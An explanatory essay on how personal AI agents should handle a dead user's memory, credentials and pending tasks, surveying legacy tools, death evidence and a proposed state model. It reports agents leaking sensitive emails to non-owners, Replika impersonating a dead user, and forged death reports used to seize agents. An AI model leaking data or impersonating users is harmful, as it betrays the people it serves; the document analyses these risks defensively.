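# What a personal AI agent should do with memories and pending tasks after its user dies

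## What a personal AI agent holds when its user dies

A personal AI agent is an AI system that remembers one person, its user, and acts for that person through accounts and tools. It might read mail, book a flight or pay a bill while the user does something else. These agents became mass-market products in 2026. Some users will die with a task unfinished, and the agent will carry on as before unless it learns of the death.

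When its user dies, a personal AI agent still has a memory of the user, the credentials that open the user's accounts, a set of pending tasks, and the ability to speak in the user's name. It is useful to distinguish these four because stopping every task leaves the memory intact for anyone who can log in, and deleting the memory does not cut off a bank connection.

OpenAI introduced its personal agents, called dots, on 29 September 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe them as always-on agents that make progress between conversations. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and sets what it may do independently. The dot then works on its own cloud computer. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel and budgeting among the jobs dots can do. The launch excluded Pro subscribers in the UK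 and the European Economic Area, but OpenAI has since begun extending access to them, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today*.

Google's Gemini Spark is similar. It runs on dedicated machines in Google's cloud, takes tasks through its own Gmail address and browses the web through Chrome, as The Next Web's *Gemini Spark, a 24/7 agentic assistant you can email like a colleague* (2026) reports. Meta released a third such agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026, and it reached the top of Apple's free app chart, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Muse Rival Arrives Half-Baked* (2026).

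A dot or a Spark agent runs on a cloud computer, so it can keep working after every machine in the user's home has shut down, whereas a program on a laptop stops when the battery runs out.

After its owner dies, an email account only collects messages. Relatives can argue for months over who may read it, and the old messages will still be there, much as the owner left them. An agent left alone for the same months may have spent money, answered people and rewritten its own notes. A standing bank order or a scheduled email also outlives its owner, but each does one fixed thing that somebody can look up. An agent chooses the means to ends its user specifies, which is how *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, distinguishes agents from earlier software.

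Before any of these products existed, Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, wrote a 2024 article for *The Atlantic*, "We Need to Control AI Agents Now", warning about agents left running. Zittrain expanded on the warning that October in a podcast, Zittrain, Frazier and Patja's *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (2024). Many services require their user to keep taking some action, such as renewing a subscription, and each action is a natural checkpoint. An agent can keep running without such action, and "whoever got it started might be long gone". Somebody could buy ten years of computing in advance, or endow a program like a cemetery plot. Zittrain also described a $500 bot that harasses a stranger online long after its owner has forgotten the grudge. Zittrain proposed a remedy based on internet routing, where routers discard a packet of data once it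 has made a set number of hops. An agent would likewise stop after a certain number of steps until a human revived it.

Dots and Spark are easier to control than the programs Zittrain had in mind, because one company runs each of them and can switch it off. But when an ordinary subscriber dies, the agent can keep running unattended in the same way, even if nobody meant harm or paid in advance, as long as charges to the card on file still go through.

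### What the memory consists of

Memory means everything the agent stores about the user. It includes transcripts of what the user typed or said and what the agent replied, notes the model has written about the user, such as "prefers aisle seats", and files that the user uploaded or the agent produced. It also includes a search index, which represents each passage of the stored text as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for passages that have similar meanings. Software typically creates these lists and uses them to retrieve the passages closest in meaning to the current task.

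A transcript is evidence of what the user said, while a note is the model's interpretation of the transcript and can be wrong. Deleting the transcript may leave the note and the index entry behind.

Over time, ChatGPT has taken over more of the note-writing. OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming* describes the changes. The first version, saved memories, came out in April 2024. ChatGPT wrote these notes only during a conversation, mostly on a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip in July, and they went stale. On 10 April 2025, ChatGPT gained the ability to draw on chats outside the saved list (*ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations*, 2025). It did this with the first version of what OpenAI calls dreaming, a background process that synthesises notes from the chat history without a request from the user. In June 2026, OpenAI rebuilt the whole memory system on dreaming and added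 a summary page where users can read and correct the highlights. The company designed the system for hundreds of millions of users and for spans of several years.

The new system also revises notes as time passes. In OpenAI's example, it changes a note that the user is going to Singapore in July to say that the user went, once the trip is over. If the user died before a planned trip, a system built this way could record the trip as completed after its date had passed. Anyone who later needs to know what the user intended would want the notes as they stood on the day of death.

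OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes several steps for removing a fact from ChatGPT. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, and deleting the saved memory leaves the chat in place. The "Don't mention this again" option reduces future references to the fact but does not delete it from its source. Users also have to delete uploaded files separately and disconnect any app that holds the information, though past conversations that drew on the app's content remain. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

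OpenAI calls the summary page a high-level view that may omit less relevant details and details from sources that the page does not display individually. A bereaved relative who prints it may therefore not have a complete record of what the agent holds.

### Credentials, pending tasks and the user's name

A credential is anything that lets the agent into an account, such as a password, a passkey (a cryptographic key that replaces a password), a payment permission, or a token. A token is a string of characters that a service issues so that software can get in without the password. It works until it expires or someone revokes it, even after the account's owner dies.

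In ChatGPT, users connect an account separately from setting what the agent may do with it. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that app permissions determine when ChatGPT can read from a connected account or act on the user's behalf. By the end of October 2026, US users could connect accounts including iCloud mail and calendars, bank accounts and an Experian credit report. OpenAI had also begun to let people sign in to other companies' products with a ChatGPT account, which makes that account itself a credential.

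Since 28 October, some US subscribers have been able to text their dot, and OpenAI tells them that nobody else can text it. Presumably the check is tied to the phone or its number. If so, a relative with a dead user's unlocked phone could send the dot instructions that look exactly like the user's.

A pending task is anything the agent has begun, scheduled or promised but not finished. Some tasks run on a schedule. ChatGPT users, for example, can have a finished task repeat daily, weekly or monthly. Others start when something happens in a connected account, and OpenAI supports triggers such as a new Gmail message. A death brings a burst of mail, and each condolence could set off a task that the user designed for ordinary correspondence.

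How much of this continues after the user dies depends on what they approved in advance. When one of these event-triggered tasks needs approval, ChatGPT pauses it until the user reviews it, so after a death the task stays paused. Actions the user had already allowed still go through.

Few users will have set an end date for their recurring tasks. *The Recurring Task Your Agent Scheduled With Nobody To Inherit*, an engineering blog post about workplaces, argues that people who ask for a weekly task assume it will stay useful and, if asked when it should stop, will say to leave it running. Its hypothetical example is a Tuesday reminder that still fires six months later, after the user has changed teams and the system it was meant to check has been shut down. This is an engineer's argument, not a measurement, but it is plausible and applies to households at least as well as to offices. A manager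 may eventually notice a task left running by a former employee, but there may be nobody to do so for a user who lived alone.

The ability to speak in the user's name is harder to identify than the other things the agent holds, because it comes from combining them and no file contains it. When an email comes from the user's address and concerns a matter the user was known to be dealing with, the recipient has no reason to doubt who sent it. Cheong and colleagues stress that agents send emails and sign up for services in ways that create commitments and lead other people to rely on those commitments. For example, a seller may turn away another buyer, or a hotel may hold a room.

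People have long acted for one another, and US law has terms for the relationship. The principal is the person someone else acts for. The person acting is the agent, called a "human agent" here to avoid confusion with an AI agent. The relationship arises when the principal shows that the other person is to act for them, the other person consents, and the principal keeps a right of control. While alive, the user of an AI agent is its principal. Death removes the person with the right of control, and it ordinarily ends a human agent's authority, which is the power to act for someone else with legal effect.

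It is doubtful that an AI system can be an agent in the legal sense. Cheong and colleagues argue that it cannot yet, partly because control over its behaviour is shared by the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who built the product, and the user. When the user dies, the others remain, so the provider may be the only party still able to stop the agent.

Agents are also bad at working out who is entitled to instruct them. Cheong and colleagues cite 2026 tests by Shapira and colleagues in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing Social Security numbers, bank details and medical records after someone other than the owner presented a request as urgent. After the owner dies, nearly every request comes from someone else, and a fair number really are urgent.

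### Ana's case

Ana and her agent are invented, and the agent is somewhat more advanced than any consumers could get in the spring of 2026. Ana is 61 and lives alone in California. She dies on Monday 4 May 2026. Her daughter tells the agent on Thursday 7 May, and a court appoints an executor on 29 June.

On 5 May, with no word of the death, the agent buys an appliance for $310. It also has ten pending tasks.

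| Pending task | What brings it to a head |
|---|---|
| Transfer $1,900 in rent | The rent date |
| Refill a prescription | The refill date |
| Deal with a $640 hold on a flight | The end of the hold |
| Sell 200 shares at a set price | The market reaching that price |
| Follow up a $7,500 offer for a car, made in Ana's name and still unanswered | The seller's reply |
| Send an email to Ana's estranged brother | The clock, on Friday 8 May |
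| Arrange for the dog, which is in boarding | The end of the booking, on Friday 8 May |
| Deliver a report, which is paid work, to a client | The client's deadline |
| Give $50 to a charity | The monthly date |
| Post on social media | The clock, every day |

The market could move or the seller could act at any hour, and the seller has no reason to know that Ana is dead. The email and the dog's care are both due the day after her daughter gets in touch. The agent can leave the email unsent, but somebody has to look after the dog in person.

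The agent has written 300 notes about Ana's life. Of these, 180 cover her household and money, and whoever settles her affairs will probably need them. Another 80 concern her health and private life. The remaining 40 record what other people confided in her, and those people may not know that an agent kept a note of it.

Ana's daughter is probably an heir, a person who inherits, but that does not by itself give her power to manage the estate. Being Ana's legacy contact, the person a user names on a platform to receive data or manage an account after death, would not be enough either. The executor, the person whom a will names or a court appoints to settle the estate, manages it. ("Executor" here includes the court appointees whom lawyers call administrators.) For the 53 days from 7 May until 29 June, Ana's agent has a report of her death but no court-appointed executor to turn to.

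## Making arrangements while the user is alive

A user can settle some of what will happen to a personal agent before dying, but has to combine several arrangements. Apple, Google, Facebook and Microsoft each let people choose someone to receive their data or look after their account when they die. These tools cover the mail, photos, files and profiles an agent may have used. AI assistant companies appear to offer nothing comparable for the agent's own memory or pending tasks, so for those a user has to rely on a shared password, an exported copy, a will and written instructions.

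### Legacy tools for mail, photos and profiles

The table gives the main terms from Apple, Google's *About Inactive Account Manager* and Microsoft's *Gaining access to someone's OneDrive after their death*. The Facebook terms come mostly from Digital Death Directory's *Facebook* (2026), part of a University of Manitoba guide to what platforms do when a user dies.

| | Apple Legacy Contact | Google Inactive Account Manager | Facebook legacy contact | OneDrive Digital legacy |
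|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the user can name | Up to five people, usually over 13 | Up to 10 people | One Facebook friend | A contact with a Microsoft account |
| What starts the process | The contact's request | 3 to 18 months without activity | A friend or relative reporting the death | The contact's request, then a 72-hour wait |
| Proof | Access key and death certificate | A check of the contact's phone number | Death certificate, obituary or memorial card | A code from the user |
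| What the contact gets | Photos, messages, notes, files and device backups | The types of data the user chose for that contact | Limited control of a memorial profile, and a copy of posts and photos if the user allowed it | Read-only access to files and photos |
| What the contact does not get | Purchases, passwords, passkeys and payment details | Anything the user did not choose, and some data Google never shares | The login and private messages | Outlook mail and the rest of the Microsoft account |

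Apple's arrangement depends on an access key, a code that Apple generates when the user names a contact. The contact needs the key to apply for access and again to open the account. If the contact accepts an invitation by iMessage, their device saves the key. Other contacts need a printout or a file, which is easy to lose, and Apple cannot replace a lost key. This is probably because of the encryption. Apple splits the underlying key into two parts and gives one to the contact, and neither part alone reveals anything about the whole.

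A family without the access key can still request access, but the process is slower. Apple generally asks for a death certificate and may also ask for a court order. In the US, according to Digital Death Directory's *Apple* (2026), relatives who want access need a court order naming one person as the rightful inheritor. Even then, Apple cannot remove the passcode from a locked phone without erasing the phone. If an agent kept its memory only on that phone, this would delete the memory too.

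Once Apple approves a contact's request, the dead user's original account stops working. An agent that reads iCloud mail would presumably lose its connection, so it could not act on new messages or see replies to anything it had already sent. Apple deletes the account three years after the first approval. Users cannot leave someone their photos but withhold their messages, and any contact can delete everything without the others' agreement.

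Google's tool is triggered by inactivity, and a death certificate does not speed it up, as Digital Death Directory's *Google* (2026) points out. If Ana had chosen the shortest wait, three months, her contacts would have heard from Google in early August at the earliest, about five weeks after the court appointed her executor. With the longest wait, they would have heard in November 2027.

An agent that keeps running after its user dies could delay the release further. Google judges activity by sign-ins, recent entries in the account's activity log, use of Gmail and check-ins from Android phones. It doesn't specify on its help page whether an agent's use of the account counts. If it does, an agent that kept reading Ana's Gmail could make the account look active indefinitely, and her plan for her death would never start. Developers of agents that use Google accounts should find out which of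 the agent's actions restart the inactivity period.

The user can also set an automatic Gmail reply for people who write after the account becomes inactive, and can ask Google to delete the account. Google gives the contacts three months to download their share before it deletes the account (Google, 2021). Deletion could then come too soon for an estate, because bills and password resets may still be arriving in the mailbox. If the user makes no plan, Google may delete the account after two years of inactivity.

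Facebook's tool, introduced in February 2015, gives the contact much less to do. *Adding a Legacy Contact* (Callison-Burch, Probst and Govea, 2015) describes the contact as a relative or friend who manages the account. According to The Next Web, the contact must already be a Facebook friend. Everplans, a guide to planning for death, noted at the launch that users could choose only one. The contact can pin a post, change the profile picture and answer friend requests. Users can choose "Delete After Death" instead. If a user dies without choosing either option, Facebook turns the profile into a memorial that nobody can edit. Instagram has its own setting, which is easy to overlook.

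Meta's *Memorialization* policy lists protection against attempted logins as one purpose of a memorial profile. Ana's agent posts on social media every day. If it posts to Facebook, reporting her death there may be the quickest way to stop it, though the policy doesn't specifically address automated posts.

Microsoft's Digital legacy covers OneDrive, its file storage service. The user invites a contact, and once the contact accepts, gives them a code that never changes or expires. The steps Microsoft lists don't include providing a death certificate. For all other data, Microsoft will consider a release only after it is served with a valid subpoena or court order, and it may still refuse. In Germany, heirs can apply to customer support with documents instead, as can close relatives in China. Families don't need to report the death. Microsoft freezes Outlook.com and OneDrive accounts after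 a year of inactivity, deletes the messages and files soon afterwards, and closes the whole account after two years.

### What AI companies publish about dead users

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), updated on 18 May, and *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on 24 August, make no provision for a user's death. An essay on the site veda.ng reports that Ars Technica had found no OpenAI policy on dead users in December 2025, around the time of a dispute with the estate of Suzanne Adams over chats. The same essay reports that OpenAI's 2026 guides to ChatGPT's memory describe no way to name an executor or submit a death certificate.

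Existing rules are poorly suited to users who have died. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT conversations until the user deletes them. In some US states, a representative can make a privacy request for the user but must show authority, such as signed written permission. OpenAI may also require the user to verify their identity separately, which a dead user cannot do. The policy does not specify whether a court's appointment of an executor would be enough.

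A relative who has the password avoids this difficulty. According to OpenAI's *Deleting your ChatGPT account*, a person who is signed in can delete the account by opening the settings, entering the account's email address or phone number, typing DELETE and confirming. Anyone who cannot sign in has to submit a verified request through OpenAI's privacy portal. If Ana's agent ran on a ChatGPT account and her laptop was open, her daughter could have erased all 300 notes on 7 May, while the executor, with a court order but no password, might have had to argue for weeks to read any of them.

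The chatbot would probably not have objected. *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou, 2025) reports a small test of ChatGPT and Replika, a companion chatbot, by researchers at the University of California, Irvine. They opened three accounts on each and gave the chatbots invented details, including a name, an age and a mock credit card number. A day later they asked what would happen if the user died, and then posed as a friend of a dead user.

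ChatGPT referred requests to delete or transfer the account to OpenAI, refused to reveal personal data and declined to impersonate the dead user. But it indicated that someone with access to the account could have the chat history or memory deleted, with no check that the user had died. Replika disclosed personal and financial details and agreed to impersonate the user. Six accounts are too few to measure how often this happens, and both products have changed since. A chatbot's description of its maker's policy is also weak evidence of that policy. Still, the test shows why a user should not count on the assistant to protect its memory from whoever is logged in.

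According to estate-planning articles cited by veda.ng, Anthropic's public documents in June 2026 described no process for bereaved families and no way to transfer an account. Gemini belongs to the same Google account that Inactive Account Manager covers. A user can leave someone their Gmail and Drive files, but according to veda.ng, Google's public help pages do not list Gemini's memory among the things a user can share. A contact could therefore receive all the emails Gemini had read without the notes it made from them. Meta's memorialization policy covers Facebook and Instagram profiles but does not mention the company's AI assistant.

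None of these documents has a rule for scheduled tasks after a death, so those tasks will presumably carry on as before.

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature sends alerts about possible self-harm and is not a legacy contact, though its name may suggest one. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the user names one adult, who must accept within a week. If automated systems detect that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that raises a serious safety concern, trained staff review the case. If they agree that the concern is serious, ChatGPT sends the contact a short notice, without chat details or transcripts, encouraging them to check in on the user.

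OpenAI uses the feature only for safety concerns, so the contact gets no right to read, delete or control anything after the user dies. The name is likely to confuse people, since Google and Microsoft both use "trusted contact" for the person who receives a dead user's data. Ana could not have used the feature anyway, because OpenAI began to release it on 7 May 2026, three days after she died.

People have proposed a real equivalent. Van Kempen and colleagues want users to be able to order deletion after death or after a set period of inactivity, preferably with a legacy contact helping to verify the death. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *In-Memoriam / Legacy Draft Access for Deceased Users*, a ChatGPT user signing as MDD asked for a way to leave a chosen document to named people. OpenAI would release it only after receiving proof, such as a death certificate or a grant of probate, and after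 a delay of perhaps 90 days. This would suit someone like Ana better than handing over the whole account, because she could leave advice to her daughter without also passing on her health notes. Neither proposal covers pending tasks.

### Passwords, exports and wills

Several password managers offer emergency access. The user names a contact and sets a waiting period, typically between a day and a few weeks. When the contact asks to open the password vault, the service notifies the user, who can refuse. If the user does not respond before the waiting period ends, the vault opens. Other password managers rely on a printed recovery sheet that the user leaves somewhere safe.

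Emergency access can supply the passwords that Apple withholds from a Legacy Contact, provided the user keeps them somewhere other than iCloud Keychain. It may still fail if the accounts also require a code sent to the user's locked phone. An agent that handles the user's mail could also block access. The request to open the vault arrives as a security warning about something the user did not do, so an agent instructed to deal with suspicious requests might refuse it on Ana's behalf and shut out the person she had chosen. Agents should leave these notices alone, or ask the user about them while the user can still answer.

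Passwords also give all-or-nothing access. Anyone who signs in to Ana's agent can read all 300 notes and give the agent new instructions. Ana might have been happy for her daughter to see the 180 notes on her household and money, but the password would also open the 40 notes on what other people had told her in confidence. Someone who has the password may still not be legally allowed to use it.

Exporting the agent's data avoids giving anyone control of the agent. ChatGPT users can download their history and data from the account's data controls, and veda.ng advises doing so while the password still works and storing the file next to the Apple access key. The file only includes what was in the account on the day of the export. If Ana had made one in January, it would probably have missed the car offer and the hold on the flight, which her executor would need to know about first. Anyone who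 found the file could also open it and read her private conversations. Making a yearly export, storing it encrypted and keeping the password separately would reduce both problems but not eliminate them.

A will can name AI accounts. veda.ng suggests a clause that explicitly mentions saved memories and lets the executor obtain, download, delete or refuse the contents of accounts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Apple. According to veda.ng, the clause will not bind a company that has no process for such requests, though it could help a judge. The site also advises against putting passwords in the will, because wills become public court records in many US states.

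The suggested clause covers only contents, which is enough for a mailbox. For an agent, the will should also specify whether the executor may give the agent instructions, such as to finish the report for Ana's client, or may only read what the agent holds. Where a platform has its own legacy tool, the user's choice there usually overrides the will under US state law, so the two should match. A will also takes time to have any effect. Ana's executor took office 56 days after her death, long after several of the ten pending tasks had come due.

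### Choices that go out of date

Surveys on this subject more often measure what people want than what they have done. In one survey that van Kempen and colleagues summarise, most of the 1,020 Australian respondents wanted some control over how others would manage and share their data after death. In another, of 2,749 people in Japan, many preferred deletion, and about 20% would allow commercial use of their data if they were paid while alive. Other studies in the same summary found that most people start thinking about a digital legacy after an emotional event, such as the death of someone close. This suggests that many people never get round to it, and that those who do may not review their choices for years.

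That matters if, for example, a user named a spouse on every platform, then divorced and forgot about those designations. On Apple, the ex-spouse still has the access key and needs only a death certificate to apply. If Apple approves the request, the ex-spouse can read the messages and delete the account before an executor has seen it. Google doesn't notify the contact when the user sets up the plan, so the ex-spouse has no reason to bring it up, and Google will send them the download link after the waiting period.

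With OneDrive, an ex-spouse could get access while the user is still alive. The code does not expire, and the listed steps do not include proof of death, so the ex-spouse could ask for access at any time and wait 72 hours. Microsoft copies the user on its emails to the contact, so a living user might notice one, but an agent that files routine mail might file it before the user sees it.

The user can correct all of this by changing the contacts after a divorce, a death or a quarrel. An agent could remind the user to do so, because it has more information about changes in the user's life than any of the platforms. It could ask once a year whether the same people should still receive the same things.

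### An instruction sheet for Ana's agent

Written instructions to the agent can cover what the platforms leave out. Ana could have fitted hers on one page.

| Subject | Ana's instructions |
|---|---|
| Whom to tell | Her daughter, then the executor once a court appoints one. Tell the dog's boarding kennel and the client waiting for the report that she has died. Write to them as Ana's AI agent, never as Ana. |
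| What to finish | Ask the kennel to keep the dog until her daughter can collect it. Start nothing new and buy nothing. Leave the email to her brother unsent. List every other task and its deadline for the executor. |
| What to delete | The 80 notes on her health and private life and the 40 notes of what others confided, once the executor confirms that no claim or dispute requires them. Until then, keep them unread. |
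| Who may read what | The executor may read the 180 notes on her household and money. Her daughter may have whatever she needs for the dog and the funeral. Nobody may read the other 120 notes. |

Ana should have kept the sheet as a dated file, with a printed copy beside her will. If she had told the agent her wishes only in conversation, it might have kept them as a note and later shortened "nobody may read" to something vaguer. The executor can also check the agent's behaviour against the printed copy.

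The sheet records what Ana wanted, but it may not give the agent legal authority to carry it out. Even extending the dog's kennel stay costs money, which by then belongs to the estate. The agent could at least follow the instructions not to act, which would have stopped the email to her brother from going out on 8 May.

None of this would have prevented the $310 purchase on 5 May, because the agent did not yet know that Ana was dead. She could have told the agent to stop spending whenever it had not heard from her for a day. That might have prevented the purchase, but it would also have blocked spending every time she took a day off from her phone.

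## Establishing that the user has died

A personal agent cannot directly detect its user's death. In the days and weeks afterwards, it might receive a relative's message, a news notice, a death certificate or a match in an official register. These differ greatly in how soon they arrive and how often they are wrong.

### What silence is worth

Suppose a million people use an agent and 0.8% of them die each year. That is close to the US death rate for people aged 55 to 64, which was 844 per 100,000 in 2025, as Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026), in *Mortality in the United States*, report. About 670 of the users then die in a month. Suppose also that 2% of the living go quiet for a month because they are travelling, in hospital or tired of the product. That is about 20,000 people. The chance that a user who has been silent for a month is dead is therefore:

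670 / (670 + 20,000) ≈ 3%

The answer varies greatly with age. The table repeats the calculation with actual US death rates, still assuming that 2% of living users go quiet.

| Age | US deaths per 100,000 in 2025 | Share of silent users who are dead |
|---|---|---|
| 35–44 | 204 | 0.8% |
| 55–64 | 844 | 3.4% |
| 65–74 | 1,743 | 6.8% |
| 75–84 | 4,087 | 15% |
| 85 and over | 12,788 | 35% |

The 2% figure is invented, and the result depends on it as much as on the death rate. If only 0.1% of living users went quiet for a month, 40% of the silent users in the first example would be dead. The rate is probably closer to 0.1% among people who talk to their agent every morning, so an agent should compare a silence with the user's own habits. Even then, Ana had been dead for only three days when her daughter got in touch, and three days of silence mean very little for most people.

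The agent also has to leave its own activity, such as Ana's daily social media posts, out of the count.

An agent should treat the status of a user who has stopped responding as unknown. The Social Security Administration, which pays US retirement and disability benefits, uses this category when researchers ask whether someone is alive. It distinguishes people it presumes to be living from people whose status is unknown because it has no record of their death but too little information to conclude that they are alive.

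### Messages, notices and certificates

A relative's message is often the first real evidence, and it is usually true. A 2008 audit quoted in 401(k) Specialist's *SSA Pushes Back on Claims of Widespread Death Record Fraud* found that the Social Security Administration received most death reports from funeral homes, friends or relatives, and that it treated these reports as verified and posted them immediately.

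An agent has reason to be careful with a message saying that its user has died, because it may not know who sent it. A message from the number a user has had for her daughter for years is better evidence than one from a new email address, though someone who had stolen the daughter's phone could send it too. The agent can ask a second person, whom the user named in advance, to confirm the death.

A news notice or obituary is public, but it may be about somebody else with the same name. *Patient characteristics and health system encounters of decedents not marked deceased* (Sanz Vidorreta, Dudley and colleagues, 2024) shows that even a close match can be wrong. The researchers took seriously ill patients whom a California health system listed as alive and checked them against the state's public death file. They found 677 matches on first and last name, sex and date of birth, but one of those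 patients was alive. That patient had 317 contacts with the health system after the supposed death, against an average of 3.9 for the others.

An agent can infer very little from the lack of an obituary. When the researchers checked 71 of the deaths by hand, they confirmed the date from an obituary in only 12 cases, although they had other evidence for many of the rest.

A death certificate is much stronger evidence, but it takes time. *Timeliness of Death Certificate Data by Jurisdiction and Selected Causes of Death* (Cisewski, Ahmad and Rossen, 2025) reports that in 2023, on average, 53.6% of certificates reached the US national statistics database within two weeks, 85.3% within four and 97.3% within eight. For drug overdoses, only 3% arrived within four weeks. These times include processing for statistics, so a family may get its own copy sooner. But investigations and toxicology tests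 cause some of the delay, and could easily delay the family's copy too.

An agent shouldn't decide from a photograph whether a death certificate is genuine. Images are easy to forge, and the agent has no special ability to spot forgeries. The provider should check the certificate with the office that issued it or with another independent source.

### Official registers and their mistakes

An agent cannot simply check Social Security's death records to confirm that a user died last week. The Social Security Administration's *Requesting SSA's Death Information* explains that the records do not cover every US death. The agency shares its full file only with certain federal and state agencies, and the public version, often called the Death Master File, leaves out the states' own records. According to PolicyRisk, only certified users can see deaths from the past three years in the public version.

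A missing death record does not show that a user is alive. *Concordance of Death Information Between Two Health Systems Serving the Same Region* compared the records of two health systems with the Death Master File and found that many deaths appeared in only one of the three.

A death entry can also be wrong. *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026), an audit by the Social Security Administration's inspector general, reports that the agency posted 5.6 million deaths in 2025 and later found 12,504 of them to be incorrect, or about one in 450. Since only about 3.1 million people died in the US that year, many of the postings were presumably for earlier deaths, and the error rate for recent deaths may differ. The count also excludes errors not yet found.

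From 2020 to 2024, 24,219 living beneficiaries had at least one false death record. Some errors began when a clerk typed the wrong Social Security number, and others began with a false report from a relative, a bank or another government agency.

The government has also recorded living people as dead on purpose. In April 2025 Social Security added 6,231 noncitizens to its death records after the Department of Homeland Security reported that their permission to stay had ended. It removed them in early June, according to a letter from SSA OIG (2025) to Senator Ron Wyden. An agent that relied on those records alone would have treated them as dead for about two months.

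Checking a second source only helps if it is independent of the first. Banks report deaths to Social Security and also buy its public file of deaths, so a bank could find its own mistake in the file and take it as confirmation. An obituary adds little if the relative who contacted the agent also wrote it.

### No common way to verify a death

*The Unfinished Digital Estate* (Flanagan, Kiser and Saxe, March 2026), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, found no standard way for a service to request and verify a person's death or incapacity, or to withdraw a notice sent by mistake. So even if Ana's bank had established that she was dead, it would have had no standard way to tell her agent, or to correct itself if it was wrong.

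The paper describes a partial solution called MOSIP (Modular Open Source Identity Platform), software that governments can adopt for national identity schemes. It connects to the civil registry, so a bank or social network that has already verified someone's identity can later confirm their death from a legally accurate source. The law may also allow some organisations to be notified of deaths directly.

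MOSIP lets a death notice be revoked, which allows for mistakes, faked deaths and cases in which a court declares a missing person dead and the person later returns. It doesn't determine who inherits an account or may use it, and it cannot help with a death that nobody has registered. Still, an agent could use the same basic arrangement, with one trusted source sending both the notice and any correction.

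### Weighing evidence and allowing a challenge

*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) proposes a more detailed procedure. It is a speculative design for agents that carry out a dead person's wishes on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. Its proof-of-death stage would also be useful for ordinary personal agents.

Anyone who puts down a deposit can claim that the user has died. The user decides in advance how much weight to give official registries, groups of human witnesses and the user's own silence, and how much total evidence the claim needs. Silence gains weight the longer it lasts. Once the claim has enough evidence, a challenge period begins, which is shorter when the evidence is stronger. If the user gives any authenticated sign of life, the claim fails and the claimant loses the deposit.

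Hu and Long give the sign of life this veto because a living person can prove they are alive with a single digital signature, while proving a death always requires evidence from someone else. They acknowledge that the procedure cannot prevent someone from coercing the user, and that missing people who are still alive will eventually be declared dead. People have used the project's website to draft and rehearse their wishes, but nobody has tried the procedure on a real death.

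Asking Ana's daughter for a deposit would be cruel and probably pointless, since a provider can verify her identity instead. A two-week challenge period before confirming the death is easier to justify. Ana's estate had no executor for 53 days after her daughter's report, so the wait wouldn't have delayed anyone entitled to take over.

A relative with Ana's unlocked phone could abuse the veto by pretending she was alive to keep the agent paying bills. I think a weak sign of life, such as a text, should stop the agent from releasing its memories of her, but the agent should not start spending again until she has passed a stronger identity check.

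### False reports as a route to fraud

Criminals already use false reports of death. In October 2025, the password manager company LastPass (2025) warned customers about emails with the subject line "Legacy Request Opened (URGENT IF YOU ARE NOT DECEASED)". The emails claimed that a family member had uploaded a death certificate to access the customer's passwords. A link to cancel the request led to a fake site that asked for the master password. The attackers also phoned some customers, pretending to be LastPass staff.

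Here the death report existed only to frighten a living person into proving they were alive. An agent that sends its user an "are you alive?" message with a link would train people to fall for this trick. The check should appear inside the agent's own app and should never ask for a password. An agent that reads the user's mail should also not open links in such messages, because it might hand over the password itself.

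Someone could also send the agent a forged death report to get it to release the user's notes or accept a new owner. *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a companion paper by Hu and Fangting (2026), describes a possible attack in which people buy false confirmations of death and take over a living person's agents before that person finds out. It also covers the opposite fraud, in which somebody hides a death to keep collecting what the agent earns. The paper's remedies include several independent witnesses, a challenge period and a delay before any transfer.

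These measures work best if a person gains nothing by reporting a death. The agent can stop spending without telling that person what it was about to buy, and can ask for a death certificate without revealing whether Ana had a will.

### The costs of acting too early and too late

*Social Security and the Death Master File* (Social Security Advisory Board, 2019) describes how living people who appear in the death records can have their bank accounts closed and be refused credit or employment. An agent that wrongly decided Ana was dead could leave her rent unpaid and her prescription unfilled. It could also release her 80 notes on her health and private life, which would be harder to recover from than a late rent payment because nobody could make the notes private again.

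Sanz Vidorreta and colleagues found that the California health system had failed to record 676 of 3,596 deaths among seriously ill patients, or 19%. For the 71 deaths they examined closely, they counted 106 letters sent after the patient had died, 85 of them about flu shots. Across all 676, pharmacies and others requested 146 medications after the patient's death, and the health system authorised 88 of them. The researchers suspect that pharmacies generated the requests automatically. Ana's prescription refill could go through in much the same way.

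For 23 of the 71 patients, the electronic record contained information about the death, such as a clinician's note, but nobody had changed the patient's official status. An agent could make the same mistake if it filed condolence emails but kept buying things. It needs a rule that any credible mention of the user's death, wherever it appears, counts as a report.

The agent can use the silence calculation to decide how cautious to be before it gets a report. In the first example, 30 living users have gone quiet for every one who has died. Stopping a task after a month's silence is worthwhile only if carrying on for a dead user would do more than 30 times as much harm as interrupting a living one. Ana's $50 monthly donation would not meet that test. An email to her estranged brother might, because it could do lasting damage and a living Ana could easily send it later.

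When a relative reports the death, the agent should pause at once, because most such reports are true and a pause of a few days is usually easy to undo. It should wait for much stronger evidence before it releases or deletes anything.

### Four states

This suggests four states, each with its own limits on what the agent may do. The provider should enforce these states outside the language model, so that no one can switch the agent to a different state by sending it a persuasive message.

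| State | What starts it | What the agent may do | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | The user has been quiet for unusually long | Continue routine tasks the user approved, hold back unusual or irreversible ones, and try to reach the user | The user responds, or somebody reports a death |
| Reported dead | A relative's message, a news notice or an unchecked certificate | Stop spending and writing in the user's name, seal the memory, try to reach the user, and ask a person to deal with anything urgent | The user passes an identity check, or the provider confirms the death |
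| Confirmed dead | The provider has verified a certificate or register entry, found independent support, and allowed time for a challenge | Keep everything paused and sealed, and wait for someone with legal authority | That person takes over, or the user turns out to be alive |
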